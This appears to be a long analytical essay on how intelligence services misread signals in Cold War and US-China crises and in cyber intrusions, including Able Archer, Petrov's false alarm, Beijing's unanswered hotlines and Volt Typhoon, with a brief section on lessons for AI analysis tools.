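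Later writers may have reported a forecast of the fleet movement as a sighting. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, told members of Congress on 9 November that Moscow was ready to make a show of force with warships from the Black Sea. Turkey, which controls the straits the ships would have had to use, denied that the Soviet Union had asked to send any through.

Maloney's study does not mention the swans. It describes British air defence forces on Cyprus detecting a large unidentified jet, which they took to be Soviet. The jet's purpose remains unclear. The reports Maloney documents also span several days.

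Eisenhower's records also don't show anyone close to launching a nuclear strike. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, proposed 13 measures to improve readiness, including sending two aircraft carriers with nuclear weapons into the mid-Atlantic. Eisenhower approved all but the forward deployment of the tankers that refuelled America's nuclear bombers. On 6 November, commanders were asked to be especially vigilant and told that this was not a general alert.

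Reading the reports together was still understandable. State Department records show that on 6 November the US Joint Intelligence Committee expected a limited Soviet intervention with volunteer air crews and aircraft. Anyone who had read that judgement would have found reports of Soviet fighters over Syria easy to believe. The invasion was also a common cause of the reports, because it brought more aircraft into the region and made people quicker to report what they saw.

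Analysts could also attribute a real event to the wrong cause. In early September Moscow cancelled leave throughout its armed forces, and the CIA took this as a signal to Britain and France over Suez. Its analysts seem not to have connected it with Poland, where unrest was growing and where Soviet divisions moved towards Warsaw six weeks later.

Historians have the same difficulty. Maloney argues that Soviet and American bombers exchanged deliberate signals over the Arctic that November. On 19 and 20 November more than 20 Soviet aircraft flew far north, and ten days later the United States sent out 72 B-47 bombers in Operation Road Block. But the US Air Force had already asked on 8 November for clearance to fly Road Block through Canadian airspace, so the plan, at least, was not a response to the Soviet flight. Maloney treats the request as a contingency measure. He concedes that he cannot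 adequately explain the Soviet flight and that Eisenhower left no record of his reasoning.

About half the B-47s carried nuclear weapons, nearly all without the cores needed for a nuclear explosion, but a Soviet radar operator could not have seen that.

### What RYaN's officers had to look for

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, head of the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, told a conference of its officers that the United States was preparing for war and might strike first with nuclear weapons. The KGB made finding evidence of such preparations its top intelligence priority. This effort became known as RYaN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack.

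The fullest American account is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, 1990). The board, which reviews intelligence work for the president, read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. Its report stayed secret until 2015, when the National Security Archive (2015), a research group in Washington, published it after trying for 12 years to get it released. Censors have blacked out many of the sources.

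Some of RYaN's questions were sensible, such as those about military mobilisation and meetings at which NATO governments might agree to use nuclear weapons. Moscow expected 7 to 10 days to pass between a preliminary decision to attack and the attack itself, so early signs mattered. But officers abroad also had to track the movement of gold, fine jewellery and rare paintings, and the KGB's London office had orders to watch banks, slaughterhouses and post offices.

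Another order was to look for evidence of blood drives. A government preparing for war might well collect blood, but hospitals also need it in peacetime, so the likelihood ratio for a local blood drive is close to 1. When the London office reported one, headquarters praised the report as especially interesting.

From February 1983 the KGB's offices in NATO countries had to report on RYaN every two weeks, whether or not they had anything new. None of the political officers working on it in London believed an attack was near, and two told their chief that Moscow was mistaken, but they all kept sending what Moscow had asked for. In March 1984 the London office sent a top-priority cable, marked as strategically important, about a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an air base in England. The officers had found the story in a British newspaper. Later that month a junior officer sent another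 urgent message after hearing a BBC report on cruise missiles.

KGB reports from abroad normally left out their specific sources, so a reader in Moscow could not tell that the news had already been in the papers. The reader also could not tell whether the two messages were about the same event. The board describes a cycle in which worried leaders demanded more reports, and those reports worried them more.

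Much of this detail comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a senior KGB officer in London who was also working for the British. He was better placed to describe how the London office behaved than how the Politburo, the small group that ran the Soviet Union, interpreted the office's reports.

### The computer that compared two countries

The KGB also had a computer model, which the board calls VRYAN (the V stands for the Russian word for "surprise"). The KGB developed it in the mid-1970s, before Andropov's collection drive, and told the Politburo that it could no longer compare Soviet and American strength properly without one.

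The model used more than 40,000 weighted elements, according to the report that Business Insider quoted in *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program*. These covered the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had been decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered the data, and the results went to the Politburo once a month. The model set American strength at 100 and expressed Soviet strength on the same scale.

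| Soviet score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result in 1984 |
| 40 | Below this, the KGB would tell leaders it could not guarantee the country's security |

A source whose name is redacted went further and claimed that the Soviet Union would attack first within a few weeks of falling below 40. The board found no evidence that the Politburo had made plans on that basis or that the model was tied to any military plan. It could not establish how much the model influenced Soviet leaders, but suspected that the method appealed to them because almost all had trained as engineers.

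The KGB used the model to warn of an attack, but the model measured strength. The analysts linked the two by assuming that the United States might be inclined to attack if it ever gained decisive superiority, and no amount of data in the model could test that assumption. The inputs included the Soviet state budget, labour supply and currency reserves, so a bad year for the Soviet economy could make an American attack look closer even if nothing had changed in Washington. The threshold of 40 could not have come from experience, because no nuclear power had ever attacked another.

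The model was probably right that Soviet forces were vulnerable. The board thought that after a surprise American attack, they could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed for their wartime objectives. But Soviet leaders could infer little from this vulnerability about whether Washington planned to exploit it.

### Able Archer, November 1983

Every autumn NATO practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. In 1983 it ran from 7 to 11 November, when East-West relations were already tense. Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner in September, the United States had invaded Grenada in October, and new American missiles were about to arrive in Western Europe. Andropov, by now the Soviet leader, was gravely ill.

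The exercise also looked different that year. NATO tested new procedures for sending release orders, and its messages moved forces on paper from normal readiness through several stages of alert, whereas in earlier years they had started on full alert. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. Soviet planners had long assumed that a NATO attack might begin under cover of an exercise, so signs that this was only practice were not reassuring to anyone looking for such a cover.

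On 8 or 9 November Moscow told KGB offices in Western Europe to report on the increased alert at American bases and to check for signs of a coming nuclear attack. The Soviet military flew more than 36 intelligence missions, many more than in earlier years. It put air units in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert, and helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. The military suspended other flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible available for combat.

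During Able Archer, Leonard Perroots, the senior intelligence officer for US Air Forces in Europe, learned that Soviet air units had raised their alert. He recommended that American forces not raise theirs in response, and they didn't. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board called this a "fortuitous, if ill-informed" decision, because nobody had told Perroots that Soviet leaders might seriously fear an attack. That information would have strengthened the case for restraint. If American forces had raised their alert, a Soviet officer who suspected that the exercise was a cover would have seen American bases go on real alert during it. Perroots sent a letter of complaint about the episode as he retired in January 1989, and the board took it up.

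In May 1984, American intelligence agencies made the opposite mistake. They explained each unusual Soviet action separately and concluded that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. They noted that only selected air units had gone on higher alert. But the board found that analysts had no positive information about the readiness of some other units and had assumed it was normal. It also pointed out that some Soviet measures, such as keeping army trucks back from the harvest, were more burdensome than propaganda alone would have required.

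How close the exercise came to causing a war is disputed. The board had little doubt that the Soviets were genuinely worried, and it thought at least some of their forces were preparing either to strike first or to retaliate against a NATO attack. But it had difficulty judging how worried they were, because American intelligence had detected no large-scale preparations for war.

Simon Miles, a historian at Duke University, argued in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that the danger has been exaggerated. Using archives from the Soviet Union's former Warsaw Pact allies in Eastern Europe, he found that RYaN was still being built in 1983 and was not yet a working warning system. The Pact's intelligence services watched NATO exercises closely and, on his reading, knew that Able Archer was an exercise. He thinks later writers described a limited military reaction as a near-catastrophe.

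Some of the board's own evidence supports Miles. The KGB assembled 50 officers to process RYaN material only in early 1984, and London sent its two urgent reports about cruise missiles that March, so neither can explain what Soviet commanders believed the previous November. The board also produced a fused assessment of its own. It acknowledged that some of the odd Soviet behaviour had harmless explanations when each event was taken alone, but it treated the events as a pattern and found that the pattern strongly suggested real fear. That conclusion may well be correct, but the board did not establish how independent the pieces of evidence were.

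The National Security Archive's *The 1983 War Scare* (2013), a collection of documents from the period, suggests that Soviet behaviour mixed bluster with real worry, which seems the best reading. Miles is more convincing on how close the exercise came to war, but the board's evidence on how RYaN distorted reporting holds even if November 1983 was fairly safe. Perroots's decision looks sensible on either account. If Soviet commanders knew they were watching an exercise, there was no attack to prepare for, and if they didn't, an American alert would have made things worse.

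### Petrov's false alarm

Six weeks before Able Archer, on the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched an intercontinental missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds, which had registered on the satellite's sensors as the heat of missile engines.

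He explained his reasoning to David Hoffman of the *Washington Post* in 1999. Nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles, he said, because the other side would still have nearly everything it needed to retaliate. He also knew that the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it.

Petrov was doing a rough version of the calculation in the previous section. Suppose, with invented numbers, that false alarms from satellite faults show five missiles or fewer 90% of the time, while a real first strike would look that small only 1% of the time. Seeing so few missiles then divides the odds of an attack by 90. A computer that reported only "launch detected, high confidence" would have left out the number of missiles, the most useful fact in the data.

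The reassurance depends on what kind of attack the officer expects. Soviet leaders also feared a "decapitating" strike, in which a few accurate missiles would kill them before they could order retaliation. If half of all plausible attacks looked like that, the same report of five missiles would reduce the odds of a real attack by less than half. Petrov had good reason to discount a decapitating strike in September 1983, because the missiles Moscow most feared for such a strike, the American Pershing IIs, did not reach West Germany until later that year. A colleague who had just read RYaN's instructions might have weighed the same alarm differently.

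Ground radars showed no missiles, but at first this was only weak evidence against an attack. The board estimated that Soviet radars gave about 13 minutes' warning of an intercontinental missile, while satellites and other newer sensors gave about 30. For roughly the first 17 minutes, the radars would therefore have shown nothing even if the attack had been real. Software that from the start counted the lack of radar detections as evidence against an attack would have reached the correct conclusion through faulty reasoning.

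Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might have reached the same conclusion without him. The account of his reasoning also comes largely from interviews he gave years later. Still, he corrected a sensor's reading by using what he knew about how wars start, which is one thing people hope AI fusion could do.

### What carries over to AI

RYaN's orders offer the clearest lesson for AI. The KGB asked its officers for signs of an attack and rewarded them for finding some, but it did not ask as urgently for signs that no attack was coming. An LLM that is asked every day for indicators of Chinese attack preparations has much the same task, and it may report ordinary events, such as blood drives, as indicators every day.

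Other parts of the comparison are weaker. VRYAN applied weights to data that people selected and entered, and could not read news reports itself. An LLM could have read the Greenham Common story, recorded which newspaper it came from, and perhaps noticed that the BBC was reporting the same exercise. The officers in London exaggerated partly to satisfy their headquarters, and only experiments can show whether a model also favours the answer its instructions suggest.

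The cases also come from a biased sample. Every Cold War crisis that historians can study ended without a nuclear war, so the record cannot show how often a false assessment would lead to one. The sample also makes restraint look safer than it is, since people remember Petrov and Perroots because no attack came. In October 1973 Israeli intelligence dismissed Egyptian and Syrian preparations as exercises and defensive moves, and both countries attacked. A system designed to imitate Petrov would also need to be tested on cases like the 1973 attack.

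Gaps in the archives distort the sample further. The declassified text of the board's 1990 report never mentions Petrov, although his false alarm happened in the year the board studied most closely. By contrast, writers have repeated the Suez story for decades on thin evidence, so an LLM's training data probably contains many accounts of the swans and very few mentions of the Turkish denial.

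## How Washington and Beijing have read each other's silence and words

In crises in 2001, 2022 and 2023, American officials tried to reach their Chinese counterparts and got no answer. Nothing that has emerged since suggests Beijing was preparing to attack on any of those occasions. In late 2020, Chinese officials feared an American attack and did answer when their American counterparts called.

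### The Hainan collision, April 2001

At 9:07 a.m. on 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3, a slow propeller-driven surveillance aircraft, about 65 miles off the Chinese island of Hainan. The fighter crashed and its pilot, Wang Wei, died. The damaged EP-3 landed at a Chinese naval airfield 26 minutes later, and China held its 24 crew members for 11 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001).

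Joseph Prueher, the American ambassador, spent the day trying to reach the foreign ministry, which would not take his calls. The ministry urgently summoned him at about nine that evening. In an oral history in The Wire China (2026), he said that Chinese officials like to agree on a plan before talking to anyone. By the time he arrived, they had chosen a negotiator and prepared a list of accusations and demands.

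American officials had several explanations at the time. The Los Angeles Times' *Talks Nearly Out of Control in Early Hours* (2001) reported that some pointed out it was a Sunday, when the Chinese government mostly shuts down, and said rivalry between the army and the central government had made things worse. The Congressional Research Service also considered a deliberate strategy to push American forces back from China's coast, and speculation that the army had taken charge, though it judged that President Jiang Zemin and his diplomats were in the lead.

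Later accounts suggest confusion on the Chinese side. Several years after the collision, Admiral Dennis Blair, who had commanded US forces in the Pacific, attended a seminar in Beijing where Chinese participants confirmed that they had not known what to do. He also learned that five reports of the collision had gone from Hainan to Beijing, all different.

The foreign minister, Tang Jiaxuan, was changing planes in Nice when he heard about the collision, and did not return to Beijing until 3 April. In *Remembering the 2001 Airplane Incident Between China and the United States*, Tang (2009) wrote that his colleague had "hurriedly" gone to meet Prueher that day, though Prueher had experienced the wait as twelve hours of silence. Tang paid more attention to what the Americans were doing. Their Pacific Command had published a statement six hours after the collision that did not mention the missing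 pilot, President George W. Bush had made two stern speeches, and three US warships were waiting off Hainan.

An ambiguous letter ended the standoff. Prueher (2001), in *Amb. Prueher to Foreign Minister Tang (EP-3 Incident), 2001*, wrote that the Americans were "very sorry" for the loss of the pilot, and he agreed to say the same about the unauthorised landing. Washington maintained that this was not an apology, but Tang's language experts decided that between governments it was. The letter worked because the two governments read it differently, and an AI system asked what it meant would have had to choose one of those readings.

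### Signals, indices and costs

During those 11 days the White House wanted to know whether Beijing was testing a new president. Dennis Wilder, who ran China analysis at the CIA, thought Chinese leaders wanted to contain the crisis, and he told The Wire China (2026) why. Censors were promptly deleting online calls to attack American diplomatic buildings, unlike in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Jiang also left on 4 April for a tour of six Latin American countries, and Wilder thought Jiang would not have gone if he expected real trouble. Wilder was right, but Chinese leaders were still refusing to come to the phone by about the fifth day, and White House staff were calling Wilder to ask whether he was sure.

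He was relying on a distinction between signals and indices that the political scientist Robert Jervis drew in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). A signal is a statement or act whose meaning depends on a shared understanding, such as a protest note, a promise not to attack, or Jiang's demand for an apology. A dishonest government can send one as easily as an honest government can. An index, such as Jiang's trip, is behaviour that observers treat as evidence in itself because they believe it is tied to what a government can do or intends to do.

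An index works only while the other side doesn't know who is watching it or would lose too much by faking it. Wilder has now explained in public how he interpreted the censors' actions. A Chinese government planning an attack could have the censors delete angry posts for a week, and software trained to treat such deletions as a sign of restraint would rate an attack as less likely.

James Fearon, another political scientist, argued in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) that a believable signal must expose the sender to a loss that a bluffer would not accept. A government can sink costs by spending money it cannot recover whatever happens next, for example on a mobilisation. Or it can tie its hands with a public threat, which does it no harm at first but hurts it politically at home if it backs down.

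By this test silence is a weak signal, because refusing a call is easy and a government might do it whether it is planning a war or merely offended. Silence may not be a signal at all if nobody in Beijing has decided anything, as seems to have been the case for much of 1 April 2001. It is then closer to evidence of disorder.

State media are harder to classify. A threatening editorial makes it harder for leaders to back down only if the public would punish them for it, and leaders who control the censors can limit that punishment. Jessica Chen Weiss argued in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* (2013) that permitting street protests is a more convincing signal, because protests are difficult to stop once they grow. Beijing allowed anti-American protests in 1999 and prevented them in 2001. On this view, an analyst in 2001 would have learned more from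 the absence of protests outside the American embassy than from the newspapers.

### Beijing's fear of an "October surprise"

General Mark Milley's two calls to General Li Zuocheng, in October 2020 and January 2021, followed months of American words and movements that could have looked like one plan. Milley's memo to Congress, *General Milley's Engagements with the People's Liberation Army Leaders*, includes a timeline. In July 2020, Beijing condemned a change in American policy on the South China Sea, and Washington ordered China's consulate in Houston to close. In August, the US health secretary visited Taiwan.

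A research group in Beijing counted at least 60 American reconnaissance flights near China in September 2020, 41 of them over the South China Sea. It also noticed more aerial refuelling and suggested that this might be preparation for long-distance attacks, according to *US Sent 60 Spy Planes Close to China in September* (2020), a digest from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies. In the same month, airmen with a patch showing a drone over China were practising an island assault, The Japan Times (2020) reported.

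Chinese scholars feared that the Trump administration would provoke a conflict with China to win the November election. In mid-September, PLA officials claimed that China's leaders were worried about such a plot, and by mid-October the PLA was accusing the United States of preparing to attack Chinese interests in the South China Sea.

Much of the pattern had a common cause. American policy towards China had hardened, which would have produced the diplomatic measures and many of the flights even without a planned attack. Beijing may also have received some of the evidence twice. The South China Morning Post traced the rumour of an invasion to the patch, but Global Times' *China, US hold military talks for crisis communication; ‘October Surprise’ a rumor* (2020) attributed it to American media reports of a plan to attack islands with the same type of drone. An analyst with both the patch and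 the press reports on file could easily have counted them as separate evidence.

Axios' *Mark Milley's crisis* reports that the Pentagon had also brought forward a long-planned deployment to Asia by a couple of weeks to allow for COVID quarantine. Chinese analysts were unlikely to guess that reason. Mark Esper, the defence secretary, learned of the change at about the time he saw intelligence that Beijing feared a surprise strike. He told colleagues that more planes were the last thing the Chinese needed to see, and postponed the deployment until after the election. One of Axios' sources blamed Beijing's fear on conspiracy thinking and bad intelligence from bad sources.

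Esper had his staff send a reassuring message through a back channel. Chinese and American defence officials spoke on 20 October, and two days later Esper told Milley to contact Li. Milley wrote that he could reach the PLA only through the defence attaché in Beijing, and that each call took days or weeks to arrange. He and Li spoke on 30 October, a day after China's defence ministry announced Esper's assurance. Milley's call is the best known of several reassurances and came near the end.

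The fear continued after the election. Milley wanted another call before 20 November, but his timeline doesn't list one. President Trump dismissed Esper on 9 November, and in December the PLA refused to attend a regular meeting on maritime safety. Then, on 31 December, the PLA asked for a call and offered 8 or 15 January. The request came before the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January, so it cannot have been a response to it. Milley said in his Senate testimony, transcribed by Rev, that his task was to de-escalate and that 11 people attended the second call.

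*Peril*, a book by the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa, reported that Milley had promised to warn Li if an attack was coming. Axios could not confirm this. A source familiar with the conversations gave a milder version, in which Milley said that both men would know if war was approaching and that China had no reason to strike first.

By Fearon's standard, Milley's words were weak evidence of American intentions, since a government planning a surprise attack would have told Li the same thing. Postponing an exercise was slightly better evidence, provided the Chinese knew about the exercise. According to Milley's timeline, the PLA was reportedly lowering its readiness by 30 January 2021. But Trump had left office ten days earlier, so nobody outside Beijing can say whether the calls, the postponement or the inauguration calmed things down.

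### Suspended talks in August 2022

Beijing objected strongly when Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, decided to visit Taiwan in August 2022. Top Chinese officers did not return calls that week from Milley and Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, according to a Politico report described in the South China Morning Post's *China ‘justified’ in cancelling defence talks with US*. On 5 August China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs cancelled talks between theatre commanders, defence policy talks and the maritime safety meetings (*The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures*, 2022).

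Beijing explained this silence through a defence ministry spokesman, who called the measures a "necessary warning", China Daily reported. The measures were also narrower than they sounded. *US, China Trade Accusations Over Beijing's Military Action Around Taiwan* (Xue, 2022) cites Jacob Stokes, an analyst in Washington, as saying that Beijing had cancelled lower-level, more scripted talks and that channels between senior leaders remained.

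Sources disagree about how long the silence lasted. PBS (2023) described a video call in December 2023 as the first senior military communication since August 2022. But PBS's *Pentagon holds news briefing on U.S. military meeting with Chinese counterparts* (2022) reported that US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin had met the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe, in Cambodia in November 2022. In August 2023 a Chinese spokesman said that military communication had never stopped, according to the South China Morning Post's *China spells out ‘obstacles’ to resuming high-level military talks with the US*.

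Some of the silence probably also began before Pelosi's trip. Admiral John Aquilino, who commanded US forces in the region, complained in 2023 that he had tried to contact Chinese commanders every month for a year and a half without a reply, according to Semafor's *Beijing and DC’s military honchos aren't talking, and that's worrying*. Any estimate of how unusual a missing reply is depends on which of these records one believes.

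### The balloon, February 2023

On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a large Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Beijing maintained that it was a weather balloon. US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, who declined. Five days later, China's defence ministry said it had refused the call because the Americans had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023).

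American officers initially thought the balloon's route was deliberate. General Glen VanHerck, who was responsible for defending North American airspace, said so in a briefing on 6 February (Erickson, 2023). In June President Biden told donors that Xi Jinping, China's leader, had not known the balloon was there. An official who had seen the intelligence told The Irish Times (2023) that this was the government's private assessment. In September Milley told CBS News that the balloon had collected no intelligence, and that a leading theory was that high winds had blown it off a course towards Hawaii. Taiwan News noted that he still called it a spy balloon.

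If the later assessments are right, anyone who concluded in February that China had deliberately flown the balloon over America and deliberately refused to talk would have been wrong about the flight. Wei did choose not to take the call, but he was reacting to the shootdown, so his refusal was not evidence of why the balloon had come.

### Why calls go unanswered

Slow decisions explain some of Beijing's silence. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026), a study of why Beijing ignores crisis lines, points out that a junior Chinese official who talks to foreigners on his own initiative risks accusations of foreign influence. So nobody wants to speak until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days.

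Silence can also be a way of bargaining. In October 2022, Liu, a reporter in Beijing, wrote that a military spokesman had said Washington must respect China's interests if it was serious about reopening contact. RSIS (2023) suggested that taking a call during a crisis might look like giving in too early. Freeman and McFarland write that Chinese leaders think hotlines encourage American risk-taking, much as seatbelts might encourage a driver to speed.

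Protocol has also hindered communication. In 2021, Chinese media complained that Austin had asked to speak to a more powerful general instead of Wei, his official counterpart, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2021).

Broken equipment is the easiest explanation for silence to test. In March 2009, when Chinese ships surrounded an American surveillance vessel, a Pentagon adviser remembered that the line "just rang", and the two militaries did not talk for about 24 hours. But David Sedney, who negotiated the current defence line, told Fortune that Chinese staff answered test calls and holiday greetings. On anything sensitive, they promised to check with their leaders, and then nothing happened. If a test call goes through, the equipment works and the silence has a human cause. If it doesn't, the fault may still be significant, because in a war somebody could have cut the line on purpose.

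These cases suggest that silence is common when no attack is coming, so the 20% chance of silence that the worked example assumed in calm may be too low for a political crisis. No attack followed in any of them, so they cannot show how often silence would precede one. Freeman and McFarland think Beijing talked in 2020 because it thought American military action might be imminent. That single case counts against the assumption that a frightened China would go quiet. So does the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1996, when regular communication helped reduce the danger of misjudgement, according to USIP (2019), an American institute for the study of conflict.

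### Do Chinese warnings precede force?

In October 1950 Zhou Enlai, China's premier, told the Indian ambassador that China would intervene in Korea if American troops crossed the 38th parallel, the line dividing the country. Washington thought he was bluffing. Chinese troops entered Korea later that month.

In *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (2013), Paul Godwin and Alice Miller, two American specialists on China, found that Beijing tends to escalate such warnings from official protests to authoritative press commentary and then to statements by leaders, and that its threats become more explicit if the other side does not respond. They traced this pattern in the periods before China used force in Korea in 1950, against India in 1962, on the Soviet border in 1969 and against Vietnam in 1979.

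Many of Beijing's warnings were not followed by war. From 1958 it issued hundreds of numbered "serious warnings" about American ships and aircraft without going to war over them. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, used the phrase "don't say we didn't warn you" before the wars with India and Vietnam, but also in 2019 about rare-earth exports. In 2022 Chinese officials threatened forceful countermeasures over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and the PLA responded with missile launches and large exercises around the island but did not attack. Warnings also don't show when an attack will come. The Chinese ambush that began the 1969 fighting with the Soviet Union surprised a Soviet patrol.

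Godwin and Miller include crises that ended without war. The most useful part of their account is its attention to the speaker's rank. A formal government statement ranks well above an article in the tabloid *Global Times*. An LLM that summarises both as "Chinese state media warn of consequences" omits that difference.

### Military channels up to late 2026

Washington and Beijing have made many agreements to talk. Those below come mostly from Freeman and McFarland's account, and the 2020 meetings come from Milley's timeline.

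| Channel | Agreed | Record in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential telephone link | 1998 | Jiang refused President Clinton's call for several days after the Belgrade bombing in 1999 |
| Maritime safety meetings | 1998 | The PLA stayed away in December 2020 and Beijing cancelled them in August 2022 |
| Defence telephone link, with video from 2015 | 2008 | Milley and Li used it in 2020 and 2021; Wei refused to in 2023 |
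| Crisis communications working group | 2020 | It met on 28 and 29 October 2020, during the "October surprise" scare |

The defence link works more like a procedure for scheduling calls than an instant hotline. One capital requests a call, and the agreement gives the other 48 hours or more to respond, although leaders may talk sooner.

Contact recovered after the December 2023 call. The maritime safety meetings resumed in April 2024, and that September an American commander in the Pacific spoke by video with the Chinese general responsible for the South China Sea. Two months later China's new defence minister, Dong Jun, declined to meet Austin, and Beijing blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. In November 2025 Pete Hegseth, Austin's successor, met Dong and announced that the two countries would set up military channels to "deconflict and de-escalate". Freeman and McFarland called such announcements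 a ritual and doubted that this one would have any practical effect.

Beijing did give notice of its submarine missile test in July 2026, though only hours ahead, and a plan from that year would add a line for incidents involving AI. An American official in late 2026 therefore has more ways to call Beijing than Prueher had in 2001, but little more reason to expect a same-day answer. The personal contacts that helped Prueher may also be harder to find. When he suspected that the foreign ministry was not passing on his messages, he went to two men close to Jiang whom he had met for tea before the crisis. Jim Moriarty, who worked for him at the embassy, told The Wire China that he expects no such channels in the next crisis.

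## What a cyber intrusion reveals about intent

If Beijing does not answer the phone, American officials have to work out for themselves why an intruder is in a military network. They often can't tell from computer logs, especially when technicians find the intruder early, because intruders begin in much the same way whatever their aim. They get in, map the network, collect passwords and try to stay hidden. A spy then copies files, while a saboteur waits for an order to shut something down. An intruder may also be working on defence, watching the other side's hackers to learn whom they plan to attack next.

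The data that intruders steal may not reveal whether they intend to spy or to attack. In late 2023 the FBI warned a small public utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, that Chinese hackers were in its network. The security company Dragos later reported that they had been there for more than 300 days and had taken data about the utility's operating procedures and the layout of its grid. Taking such data is spying, but an attacker would also need the data to turn off the power.

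### The cybersecurity dilemma

In a security dilemma, a state arms itself to feel safer, which frightens its neighbour into arming too. Ben Buchanan, an American scholar who later advised the Biden White House on AI, argued in his book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) that breaking into networks has the same effect.

A government that wants to be able to launch a cyberattack in a war usually has to break in beforehand, because finding a way into a well-defended network and learning how to disrupt it can take months. Governments also break into foreign networks to protect their own. According to documents that Edward Snowden leaked, the US National Security Agency (NSA) broke into computers that a Chinese hacking group was using and learned about the group's targets. A government that finds an intruder takes a risk if it assumes that the intrusion is defensive, because the intruder has already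 done much of the work of an attack. The victim therefore has a reason to break into the other side's networks to find out more, and the other side may then find that intrusion.

Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is milder when states can buy plainly defensive weapons, such as fortifications. Buchanan found no good equivalent in computer networks. A government also cannot easily reassure a rival by revealing a foothold in the rival's network, because the rival would then remove the foothold.

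The United States has prepared attacks that it did not carry out. The *New York Times* reported in 2016 that American forces had placed implants in Iranian networks under a plan called Nitro Zeus, which was meant to disable Iran's air defences, communications and parts of its power grid if nuclear diplomacy failed and war followed. Negotiators reached an agreement in 2015, and the attack never took place. An Iranian official who had found the implants in 2014 would have been right that Washington was preparing an attack, but wrong to conclude that it had decided to launch one.

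The dilemma is most dangerous when the network also serves nuclear forces. In *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), Acton noted that America's early-warning satellites detect nuclear missiles but also help defend against conventional ones. China might interfere with them to help its conventional missiles reach American bases, and Washington might think Beijing was blinding it before a nuclear strike. In *Cyber Warfare and Inadvertent Escalation* (2020), he added that a state could wrongly conclude its nuclear forces were under attack if it mistook spying for sabotage, if malware accidentally spread from a conventional network to a nuclear one, or if it blamed its rival for a third party's operation. Such a mistake could be dangerous even if the intrusion could not have disabled anything.

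### Why most intrusions have not led to escalation

Cyber conflict between states has so far been rarer and milder than these arguments suggest. Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness studied 126 pairs of rival states between 2001 and 2011 and found that only 20 pairs had engaged in cyber conflict, mostly at a low level. Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov (2019) studied the war in eastern Ukraine, where both sides used hackers, and found that cyberattacks had little or no effect on the fighting.

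People also seem to treat cyberattacks as less serious than other attacks that do the same harm. In a survey experiment, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider (2019) described attacks on the United States to Americans, varying both the means and the damage. Respondents were less willing to retaliate with force against cyberattacks, even when the effects were the same.

Governments have practical reasons for restraint. Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan argued in 2019 that cyberattacks are poor tools for escalation because their effects are uncertain and often limited, and because they take so long to prepare that a state wanting to hit back at once may have nothing suitable ready. Many governments also accept spying as normal. After Chinese hackers reportedly stole the records of more than 20 million people from the US government's personnel office, James Clapper, then director of national intelligence,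 said in 2015 that one had to "kind of salute the Chinese". One exception to this restraint came in May 2019, when Israel bombed a building that it said housed Hamas hackers, although the two sides were already exchanging fire.

This evidence is good reason to doubt that a single intrusion would start a war between the United States and China. It is less helpful for judging an assessment that combines an intrusion with other signals, because the studies are mostly about whether a state retaliates for the intrusion itself. In the Taiwan example, officials might not respond to the intrusion, but the danger is that they would treat it as evidence of a coming attack and then react more strongly to the lost submarine. There is no public data on how leaders would respond to a real attack on a nuclear command network in a crisis, so researchers have to rely on war games.

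### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group of hackers who, according to American officials, work for the Chinese state. In May 2023, CISA, which helps protect US civilian networks, and its partners, including agencies in four allied countries, warned publicly that the hackers avoided detection by using legitimate tools already on the networks they broke into.

That February, CISA (2024), the NSA, the FBI and other agencies issued a second advisory that went much further. The hackers had compromised organisations in communications, energy, transport and water, according to the summary in Spry Squared's *CISA Alert* (2024). The agencies judged that the hackers were positioning themselves for disruptive or destructive attacks "in the event of a major crisis or conflict" (quoted in AHA, *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical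 Infrastructure*, 2024).

The agencies' public reasoning rested largely on the choice of targets, which they thought did not fit ordinary espionage. A small water company has few secrets worth stealing. The agencies also found that the hackers had kept access to some victims for at least five years and were trying to reach the systems that control physical equipment. In August 2025, CISA and its partners warned about another Chinese campaign to gain similar long-term access to critical infrastructure, but they described its purpose as feeding a global espionage system.

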